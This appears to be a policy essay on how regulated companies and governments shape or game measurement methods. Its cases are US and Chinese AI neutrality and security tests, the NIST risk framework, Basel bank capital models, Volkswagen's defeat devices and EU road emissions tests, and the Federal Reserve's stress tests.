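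The rule lasted less than a month. On January 27, 2021, a federal judge in Montana held that it was a substantive rule, not an internal procedure as EPA had claimed, so EPA could not put it into effect immediately. The Biden administration then asked the judge to strike the rule down, and he did so on February 1 without deciding whether it was a good way to treat evidence.

Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order calls for science that is reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty, among other qualities, and directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings as far as the law allows. Scientists have asked for most of this, but thousands of them signed an open letter against the order, largely because it has political appointees decide who has violated it.

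The order also discourages agencies from relying on very unlikely or overly cautious scenarios unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. This restriction suits a forecast of what will probably happen much better than a safety test, which exists to find out what happens in unlikely conditions. The scenario in the mortgage stress test would have been exempt from such a restriction only because Congress had written it into a statute.

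### Political neutrality as a test for AI models

In July 2025 Trump issued the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which added a political criterion to the government's assessment of the large language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. A model must be "truth-seeking", which covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and honesty about uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

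Vought, who directs the White House budget office, leaves most of the measurement open. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for results of bias tests, and Vought's example is paired prompts on political topics. A tester might request one essay for gun control and one against it, then check whether the model refuses either request or writes a weaker essay for one side. Vought sets no pass mark or list of topics, and does not require an independent tester.

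Without an agreed test, the two principles can conflict, and whoever writes the benchmark decides which one takes priority. If a user asks whether human emissions are warming the planet, a truth-seeking model would say yes, but a benchmark that treats climate as a partisan topic would mark that answer as biased. A 2025 White House memo on carbon costs already listed the human effect on climate as uncertain.

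The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further in a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the drafts. The March 2026 draft asked contractors for commercial efforts to comply with the two principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. The June draft would also let the government run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, which it would have to disclose only if it acted against the contractor for bias. Keeping the benchmark questions secret stops developers from training models to pass them, but it also stops anyone outside the government from checking the questions for political slant before the government acts against a contractor.

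The government has a good claim to choose what it buys. Under Vought's guidance, agencies should avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The guidance does not govern what private customers use, and it expires after two years unless renewed. It also leaves out a phrase in the president's order that named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideological dogma. GSA's March draft named DEI too, but the June draft removed the reference. A rule that names only one side's dogma is hard to present as neutral, so the removal improved the text, however officials apply it.

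The companies usually suspected of capture mostly opposed this method. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that raised objections in August, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, said that most contractors only use or integrate other companies' models and generally cannot guarantee that those models are neutral. If anyone could capture this method, it would be the officials who run it, by judging a favoured developer leniently or finding bias in the models of a disfavoured one.

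Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, sees the treatment of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, as a sign of such favouritism. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, had told the budget office that Grok produced claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use. Hickok also objects that vendors test themselves and that agencies only have to change existing contracts "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation has campaigned for tighter procurement rules for years, and the coalition picked its own examples, so the evidence is not a fair comparison between models. Still, if the administration took the standard seriously, it would presumably have published a test of Grok in reply.

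GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation from its purchasing regulations, which let the agency act before formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

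### Topics to remove from the NIST framework

The White House published an AI Action Plan on the same day as the neutrality order. In it, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's general guide to finding and managing AI risks. The instruction appears at the top of the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

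The framework is voluntary and produces no score, but removing a word from it can change what a company looks for. A risk assessment usually begins with a list of possible harms, and a team whose list omits misinformation may never test for it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 also gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's documents. In some cases, it provides a defence to a company that substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework. The Action Plan does not name the profile, but if NIST made the same cuts there, Texas companies could claim the defence with a narrower assessment without Texas legislators having voted on the change.

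The administration argues that "misinformation" is a contested label, and that a government agency that asks developers to control it may end up deciding what people can say. This argument has some merit, particularly when officials treat a disputed claim as settled. It is a weaker reason to remove climate change from a risk framework, where the term can mean just the emissions from running the computers.

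NIST (2026) lists these removals beside another task from the same plan, which is to study Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship. Testing a Chinese model for false statements about Tiananmen Square is testing for misinformation, although the plan doesn't call it that. This is true even if, as a defender of the plan could argue, propaganda from a foreign government is a security matter and disputes between Americans are not.

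More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, another executive order on September 29 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By the next day NIST's topic page on AI had the new name, but its link to the framework still had the old one.

### China's prescribed tests

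China specifies the political content of its AI tests in much more detail. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024 explained how to do the assessment, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but providers rely on it to register.

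China's basic security requirements for generative AI services list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to subvert state power, damaging the country's image or undermining national unity. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

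A model could pass such a test by refusing to discuss politics at all, so the standard adds two more question banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a bank of those it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% from a second bank, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A provider therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

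The defence of China's rule is that every country bans some speech, and that a provider is better off with a published pass mark than with an official's discretion. The pass marks do make the rule more predictable than the American one. But the assessment covers both harm to the state's image and leaks of private data, and a high overall score doesn't show which of the two a model avoids well. A model that does well on the political questions would probably do badly on NIST's test for Chinese Communist Party talking points, although both governments would say they were checking for bias or safety.

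### Changing the goal and changing the measurement

One proposal is to treat an order as legitimate if it openly changes the goal, and as suspect if it changes the measurement while keeping the goal. The biofuel exclusion shows why this is appealing. Congress could have announced that the credit would support corn farmers as well as the climate, and voters could have judged that choice. Instead, the credit is still called a clean fuel credit and the law still refers to the old definition of life-cycle emissions, so a taxpayer who reads that ethanol has become cleaner may not realise that only the accounting changed.

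But orders about measurement can be right. In 2007 Congress told officials to count land-use emissions, which was also a political decision about what an assessment includes, and environmental groups wanted it. The useful difference is that the 2007 order made the estimate of a fuel's emissions more complete, whereas the other order made it less complete. Judging this requires an argument about the evidence, so nobody can apply the proposal just by reading the text of an order, where even an instruction to replace a bad test with a better one would look equally suspect.

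An openly stated goal, however, does not rule out capture. If Congress had called the credit a corn subsidy, the same trade groups would have collected the same 12 cents a gallon, perhaps after the same lobbying. China's rules openly state their political purpose, but voters there cannot remove the government that wrote them. The proposal detects concealment, which is a reason to suspect capture but is not itself capture.

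In some cases the goal and the measurement are too hard to separate for the proposal to work. "Ideological neutrality" means very little until somebody chooses the questions and decides which answers count as biased, so an official who changes the benchmark also changes what the order requires. The social cost of carbon raised the same problem, over both the choice of discount rate and whether to count harm abroad.

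The proposal is more useful as a rule that officials who change a measurement but keep the goal must show that the new measurement serves the goal better. Critics can then check whether the officials apply their own reason consistently. If indirect effects are too uncertain to count, officials should drop the livestock figure as well as the land-use figure. If studies need open data, the requirement should apply equally to studies that find a chemical safe, as EPA's rule did on paper. If models have to be neutral, Grok should face the same questions as its rivals.

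Critics can work out the effect of an exclusion only if the excluded figure is still published. The Department of Energy's manual still lists the land-use emissions of each crop fuel, with a footnote that they no longer count after 2025. Congress removed the 5.75 grams from the credit calculation, but anyone can still look up the figure and calculate the effect of leaving it out.

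## When regulated firms measure themselves: bank capital models and car emissions tests

The Department of Energy calculates a crop fuel's land-use emissions itself, so Congress could remove them from the tax credit with one clause. Bank and car regulators let companies do much more of the measuring themselves, partly because the companies know more. A bank sees its borrowers' accounts and payment records every month, but its supervisor sees only a sample of files. A carmaker writes the software that runs its engines, and the authority that approves a new model sees only one car on one test bench. AI developers that choose the prompts and tools for their own tests have a similar advantage. The law also requires detail that officials could not supply. Many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and no agency has the staff to build that many for every bank.

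A company that measures itself can gain in three ways. It can shape the rule by persuading officials to adopt a method that suits it. It can exploit slack in the rule by following the method as written but using every permitted choice to improve its result. Or it can cheat by reporting something false or building a product that behaves differently during a test. Only shaping the rule can be capture of the method, because the other two leave the method unchanged. But a company that has shaped a rule often has more slack to exploit afterwards.

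### How a bank's estimate sets its own capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes capital rules that its members turn into national law. Its first accord, Basel I (1988), sorted loans into a few broad categories. A bank needed capital worth 8% of a corporate loan whether the borrower was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. Risky companies pay more interest, so the rule rewarded banks for lending to them.

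Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank replace the flat rate with an estimate of its own. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that probability into a risk weight. Then

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports a median estimated probability of default of 0.38% for unsecured loans to German companies. That estimate produces a risk weight of 65%, so a €100 loan needs about €5.20 of capital. At 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the loan needs about €6.10. Loans with estimates averaging 0.06% need only about €1.90. Required capital rises fastest with the estimate among the safest borrowers, so a bank gains most by understating the risk of loans that already look safe. Under the advanced version of the approach, the bank also estimates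 how much the borrower would owe at default and how much the bank would lose.

A supervisor had to approve each bank's model. The bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to adjust the model if its estimates did not match actual defaults.

### How banks won the use of their own models

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large international banks, began pressing for this approach in November 1997, ten months before the Basel Committee announced that it would revise Basel I. The IIF argued that banks' own models tracked risk better than the Committee's crude categories. *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012) uses documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

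Officials were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings, and two Federal Reserve economists found the rating systems of large American banks less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs. The IIF then lobbied in private and in public, and by the middle of 2000 every member of the Committee had accepted it. Smaller banks learned this from the second draft, in 2001. An official of an American association of community banks told Lall that the modelling approach was "already set in stone" by then.

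Lall attributes the IIF's success to early information it got through personal ties. A former chairman of the Committee had co-founded the IIF, and the chairman from 1998 to 2003 was a close friend of its managing director. Before the negotiations started, the IIF had set up a group to advise the Committee on the draft.

The Committee had said that the new accord should at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system. But official trial calculations showed that requirements would fall for the banks with the most advanced models. The average fall was 15.5% in an American exercise and up to 26.7% in an international one, in which banks that kept the standard approach would need 1.7% more capital.

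Other researchers doubt that this was capture. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, also used archives and interviews, and agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee. But Young finds that access did not always bring influence, and that influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Goldbach counted proposals and found that the Committee adopted 17 from transnational banks and rejected 26. American regulators did slightly better, with 18 adopted and 18 rejected. But this count gives every proposal the same weight, so it would understate the influence of a lobby that lost on 26 minor points but won its members the right to estimate their own risks.

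By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a stronger case of capture than the mortgage stress test. The Committee had written down what it took the public interest to be, its trials measured the shift away from that, and the lobbying came before the officials changed their minds. The evidence is weakest on what they would have done without the lobbying, since Basel I was crude, and Behn and colleagues note that regulators deliberately set requirements slightly lower under the new approach to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. Still, officials had reason to be wary. In 1995 the Committee had accepted banks' models for trading losses, again at the IIF's urging, although a trial had shown that different models produced widely different capital charges for the same portfolio.

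### What German banks did with the discretion

German supervisors approved the new models for one group of loans at a time, over about five years. For a while, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own risk estimates for some loans but not for others still awaiting approval. The bank had to report an estimated probability of default for both. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to test whether banks estimated risk differently when the estimate affected their capital. Their data cover loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the models, but they made about half the loans.

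| Average for loans by the 45 banks | Capital depends on the bank's estimate | Capital does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |

Banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points on average when their estimates affected capital, and slightly overestimated them when the estimates did not. The underestimate was 1.5 points in 2008 and 0.3 in 2010. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

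The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. Each estimate was of the chance that the company would default within a year, but only estimates from approved models determined how much capital a bank had to hold. Those estimates were 22% to 29% lower than the others.

Banks also understated risk most where they had the most to gain. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. Mariathasan and Merrouche similarly found that reported risk fell most at weakly capitalised banks and where the legal framework for supervision was weak. If the German banks had used actual default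 rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76% over what the rules required of them for the unsecured part of these loans.

An honest mistake could explain some of this. Models fitted to past data will underestimate defaults in a recession, and the German economy shrank in 2009. But the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans, and the gap lasted into the recovery. Behn and colleagues also consider a "winner's curse". If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is too optimistic may offer the best terms and get the loan, so the loans a bank wins will include too many whose risk it underestimated. This fits their finding that the problem lay mainly in new lending. Banks underestimated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before, while their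 estimates for existing loans did not fall when the new rules began to apply to them.

The interest rates make an innocent explanation less likely. Banks charged more on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its own low risk estimate would have had reason to charge less, because the loan would be safer and would require less capital. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the banks knew the true risk. The German credit register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them for a small part of the sample from repayment patterns and each company's total interest payments. A higher rate can also reflect other terms of a loan.

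The large banks gained most. Only they could afford to build the models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the standard approach. They also paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during the period, while the other banks as a group kept all their earnings and raised new capital. Some companies gained from the extra credit, but Behn and colleagues do not weigh that against the greater risk of bank failures. Among the 45, however, the larger banks understated default risk less than the smaller ones did, which is harder to explain by their power. Perhaps they had other ways to reduce their requirements.

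Most of this looks like exploiting slack. For example, the estimate can include a loan officer's view of a company's management, and a bank can lower the estimate by leaving out bad impressions without breaking a clear rule. If staff reported figures they believed to be false, that was cheating, but Behn and colleagues say they are not suggesting outright fraud. They also say they have no evidence of capture, since a supervisor who checks hundreds of models one at a time, without seeing the interest rates, could easily miss the pattern.

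Companies that profit from slack in a method have a reason to defend that slack, so exploiting a method can lead back to shaping it. In 2016, when the Basel Committee proposed to limit the use of internal models, the IIF replied with an 83-page letter. According to Treasury & Risk (2016), the IIF warned that the limits would have a "material impact" on lending and asked for more leeway in judging large companies. The Committee went ahead with a minimum that restricts how far a bank's models can reduce its required capital.

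### When a regulator should rely on a bank's model

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows mathematically that requiring a bank to hand over everything it knows, the obvious response to the German results, can backfire. Even if inspection costs nothing, the bank may respond by choosing to know less.

In their worked example, scaled up here to millions, a bank owes $100 million and has $100 million in cash to invest in a project that will return either $200 million or nothing. If the project fails, the bank's lenders bear part of the loss, so shareholders sometimes gain from a project that loses money overall. Four situations are equally likely.

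| Situation | Chance of success | Expected gain overall | Expected gain for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −$80 million | −$17 million |
| B | 40% | −$20 million | $22 million |
| C | 40% | −$20 million | −$8 million |
| D | 80% | $60 million | $60 million |

The regulator wants the project to go ahead only in D, and the shareholders want it in B and D. The bank can build a precise model that identifies the situation, or a rough one that only separates A from the rest. If the regulator insists on seeing every model and the bank builds the precise one, the regulator would allow the project only in D, and shareholders would expect $15 million (a quarter of $60 million). With the rough model, the regulator can tell only whether the situation is A. The project is worthwhile on average across the other three, so the regulator would allow it in all of them, and shareholders would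 expect $18.5 million. The bank therefore builds only the rough model and invests in B, C and D, for an expected overall gain of $5 million.

If the regulator lets the bank keep a second model private, the bank shows the regulator its rough model and uses the precise, private one to avoid C. The overall gain rises to $10 million, so the regulator does better when it knows less than the bank.

If the bank owes only $80 million, its shareholders have more of their own money at stake and prefer the precise model even under full inspection. The regulator should then inspect everything, and the expected gain is $15 million. In general, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full inspection is best when a bank gains either a lot or very little from understanding its own risks, and that partial inspection can be better in between. They also find that a bank produces more information when better public models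 exist, so a regulator has reason to support outside research even if it still relies on the bank.

Their analysis assumes that a bank can hide a model but cannot falsify the one it shows. In Germany, the estimates that banks showed were too low, which is a different problem. But the interest rates resemble the private model in the example, because they contained better information about risk and supervisors did not see them. The analysis suggests a drawback to collecting them, because banks might start to set rates differently if they expected supervisors to use the rates against them.

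### The laboratory cycle and Volkswagen's software

Until 2017, new types of car in Europe went through a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers in a warm room for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers knew the exact speed pattern in advance and could design engines to do well on it. The rules also let them choose favourable test conditions, such as testing a car without heavy optional equipment.

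The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and that the gap had grown to about 40% by 2015. Driving habits did not change nearly enough to explain the increase. Most of it probably came from manufacturers learning to exploit the test.

The gap was much larger for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and come mainly from diesel engines. The EU's "Euro 6" limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. According to *Proceed and adopt the second RDE package in November 2015* (2015), by the campaign group Transport and Environment, only one in ten Euro 6 diesels met the limit on the road, and the average car emitted nearly five times the limit. The European Commission (2015) gave a similar figure, an average excess of 400%.

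In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European law already banned such "defeat devices", so Volkswagen had broken an existing rule rather than exploited or weakened one.

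Exploiting the rules can be harder to distinguish from cheating, because the law allows software to reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. After the scandal, Volkswagen installed an update that kept the controls fully effective only between 15°C and 33°C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was also a defeat device, since much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year.

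### The fight over the road test

The Commission was already preparing a test on real roads, with portable instruments attached to the car, before the scandal. Manufacturers took part in the technical group that worked out the details. *Scandal-hit car industry in the driving seat for new emissions regulations* (2016), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, uses letters and emails that the Commission released to list what the European carmakers' association, ACEA, requested in October 2014 and what happened to each request.

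| ACEA's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ignore emissions before the engine has warmed up | Accepted |
| Ignore emissions after long stops | Accepted |
| Drop special high-speed tests for fast cars | Accepted |
| Cut the top test speed from 160 to 130 km/h | Set at 145 km/h |
| Give less weight to city and motorway driving | Partly accepted |
| Treat temperatures below 9°C as outside "moderate" conditions | Set at 3°C, after a first proposal of 0°C |
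| Make the use of air conditioning optional | Refused |

Nearly every accepted request removed a situation in which diesel engines pollute more. Volkswagen told the *New York Times* that one of its emails on the subject was "part of the normal exchange of expertise". That may be partly true, because a repeatable test needs limits on temperature and speed. But the Commission told ACEA that the completeness or reliability of ACEA's data on where people drive was "unknown or ambiguous". Almost every trip also starts with a cold engine, and a later package of rules brought cold starts back into the test.

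The biggest dispute concerned the "conformity factor", the number by which officials multiply the legal limit to get the limit for the road test. A factor of 2.1 raises a limit of 80 milligrams to 168. The factor exists partly because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment. The Commission put this extra measurement uncertainty at 0.2 and proposed a factor of 1.6 for a transition period and 1.2 afterwards.

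National officials voted on the proposal on 28 October 2015, about five weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) record what each government wanted.

| Position | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 (112 mg) | 1.18 (94 mg) |
| Commission | 1.6 (128 mg) | 1.2 (96 mg) |
| Spain | 2.3 (184 mg) | 1.6 (128 mg) |
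| Italy | About 3, but would accept 2.5 (200 mg) | 1.4 (112 mg) |
| Romania | 2.8 (224 mg) | 1.8 (144 mg) |
| Adopted | 2.1 (168 mg) | 1.5 (120 mg) |

Germany also wanted a higher factor than the Commission's but named no number. Ireland, Malta, Cyprus and Portugal supported the Commission. When the chairman offered 2.1 and then 1.5, most governments still found the numbers too strict. They accepted the same numbers later in the meeting, after the Commission had added other terms. One of these terms kept manufacturers' descriptions of their emission control strategies confidential. Another rewrote the second factor as 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, with a yearly review. The tolerance was two and a half times the uncertainty the Commission had estimated.

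In *Auto industry calls for a balanced real driving emissions proposal* (2015), ACEA, representing carmakers, publicly supported a road test but said they needed time to redesign their cars. Without that time, it argued, some diesel models could become unaffordable, which would lead to job losses and make it harder to cut carbon dioxide, since diesels use less fuel. Romania argued that the stricter factor would reduce pollution only slightly more than a looser one. A limit of 168 milligrams was also far below what the average diesel was emitting. However, the EU had adopted the Euro 6 limits in 2007, and the regulation required cars to meet them "in normal use".

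Corporate Europe Observatory counts at least 13 meetings between the industry and the responsible Commission department from September 2014 to October 2015. It also cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, intervened for the German manufacturers. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of deliberate action is good, and the shift is measurable. It is less clear that the industry caused all of it, because several governments without a large home-grown carmaker also asked for high factors. Governments are entitled to protect their car workers, but they made this choice in a technical committee, which more than doubled the 80-milligram limit for road tests without amending the law that Parliament and the governments had passed openly.

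Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued on this ground and won. The General Court of the European Union held that the Commission had no power to change the Euro 6 limits for the road test (*Press Release No 198/18*, 2018). It added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a difference this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard (quoted in Planetizen, 2018). Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In June 2021 the Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, advised rejecting Germany's and Hungary's appeals because the Commission had changed the limits illegally (Agence Europe's *Dieselgate*).

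The Court of Justice nevertheless set the judgment aside because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to challenge it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022). The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, which wrote a legal analysis for ACEA in 2015, explains that EU law did not stop the cities from restricting Euro 6 cars on their own streets. The 2022 judgment therefore does not establish that the factor was lawful. It also shows how hard it can be to challenge a method in court, because nobody may have a direct enough interest to sue when everyone's exposure increases slightly.

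The allowance still shrank over time. In December 2019 the governments backed a factor of 1.43 and agreed that future decisions on it should remain political (Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor*). Rules adopted in 2023 cut it to 1.1. The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* reports that the Commission's research centre found the latest diesels emitted 20 to 60 milligrams per kilometre, below the original limit even without a factor. ACEA had told the Commission in 2015 that meeting the limit under the new test "may be impossible". The cleaner cars came after the first deadline, so they don't prove that manufacturers could have complied by 2017, but they make a permanent 50% allowance hard to defend. If this was capture, it was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because even the diluted test left the public better off than the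 laboratory test alone.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

A similar dispute now concerns plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge from a socket. Their official carbon dioxide figure depends on the share of distance that officials assume people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. Its average is 30 grams per kilometre if drivers use the battery for 80% of the distance, and 75 if they use it for half.

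In March 2024 the European Commission published data from fuel meters that manufacturers must now build into new cars. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure on average, largely because drivers charged them less often than the rules assumed. The EU had already decided to lower the share of driving that the rules assume is electric, in two steps starting in 2025 and 2027. In 2025 carmakers' associations asked it to drop or delay the change.

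The carmakers reasonably argue that the new assumption penalises a car that has not changed, and that hybrids may help hesitant buyers move towards electric cars. But a government that wants to encourage hybrids could give them an open allowance and still publish a realistic emissions figure. Under the old assumption, a manufacturer can correctly report 30 grams per kilometre for a hybrid company car that emits 150 because staff never charge it.

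## Whether publishing the method protects it: the Federal Reserve's stress tests

In its yearly stress test of large banks, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, projects most of the losses with models that its own staff build and run, using detailed data from the banks. For years it kept part of those models secret so that banks could not arrange their business to suit them. Banks objected and sued. In September 2026 the Fed adopted rules that invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. Openness is an obvious remedy for capture, but it also helps the banks being tested, and the Fed's governors disagreed about which effect would be larger.

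### From an invented recession to a capital requirement

The first stress test was an emergency measure in 2009, when investors could not tell which banks would survive their mortgage losses. Officials estimated how 19 of the largest banks would fare in a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Ten needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of them found private funding within six months. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes this test. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury in 2009 and became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2022, so he is partly defending his own work.

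Congress made the test permanent in 2010. It now has four steps:

1. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession, with paths for 28 variables. In the 2026 scenario, published by the Federal Reserve (2026), unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.
2. The Fed's models turn those paths into losses and revenue for each bank.
3. From these the Fed projects the bank's capital ratio, which is its common equity (roughly, its shareholders' money) divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.
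4. The drop from the starting ratio to the lowest projected one, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer".

The buffer must be at least 2.5%. A bank must hold it on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the most important banks must also hold a surcharge, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and would fall to 9% in the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.5%, which is added to the 4.5% minimum for a requirement of 8% before any surcharge. If a different model predicts smaller losses, so that the ratio falls only to 9.6%, the requirement drops to 7.4%. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the bank then needs $6 billion less capital, although nothing about the bank has changed.

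The test has set capital in this way only since 2020. Before that, the Fed could restrict a bank's payouts to shareholders if the bank did badly in the test or its planning looked poor. Banks complained that this was subjective and unpredictable, and the Fed responded with the formula. But once the models directly affected a binding requirement, banks could argue more strongly that the Fed should propose the models in public, as it would any other regulation.

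The Fed already published each year's scenario, each bank's results, and a yearly description of the models with their main variables. It held back the full equations and the coefficients, which determine how much each variable counts. Barr compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance, because the tests are meant to show how banks would cope with conditions they did not fully expect.

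### The lawsuit and the new rules

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would publish its models and take comments on both the models and its scenarios. Banking groups sued soon afterwards, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Michelle Bowman, now vice chair for supervision, said in a release from the Federal Reserve (2025) that the Board made this commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation". FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes her disappointment that the Board moved "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The biggest banks had long wanted disclosure, but so had some governors, including Randal Quarles, who held Bowman's post from 2017 to 2021, according to Hintze (2026).

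The detailed proposal came on October 24, 2025. The Fed would publish its models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, along with the alternatives staff had considered, according to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo from Fed staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The Fed would take comments on each year's scenarios and on any "material" change to a model before using it. A change is material if it could move any one bank's projected ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by 0.1 points on average.

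In February 2026 the Board froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so it could correct the models in response to the comments before using them to set new requirements. Some commenters on the 2026 scenarios had also challenged the modelling assumptions, and Federal Reserve staff recommended leaving those points for the later decision.

The Board voted 6–1 for the final rules on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the worse result will count, which is stricter than a single shock. The banks' associations welcomed the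 rules. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, said the Fed should stop setting capital with an increasingly hollow exercise.

### What happened to required capital

The Board expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Nobody can check this yet, because the buffers are still frozen. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform. Buffers based on that result would probably have been lower on average, so the freeze may have kept requirements higher for a year.

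Barr had voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he argued that the Fed should use up-to-date results, but also objected that it had changed several models in ways that made the test milder. Milder models, healthier banks or an easier scenario could each explain part of the June result, and the headline figure doesn't separate these effects.

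The forecast of unchanged capital also depends on the Board's expectation that a new revenue model would offset most of the effect of its other proposed models. Barr (2025) said in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point. Banks would then appear to have roughly $115 billion more capital after the test's hypothetical recession. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. When the Board adopted the final rules, it asked for more comments on how to model non-interest income, so part of the offset is still unsettled.

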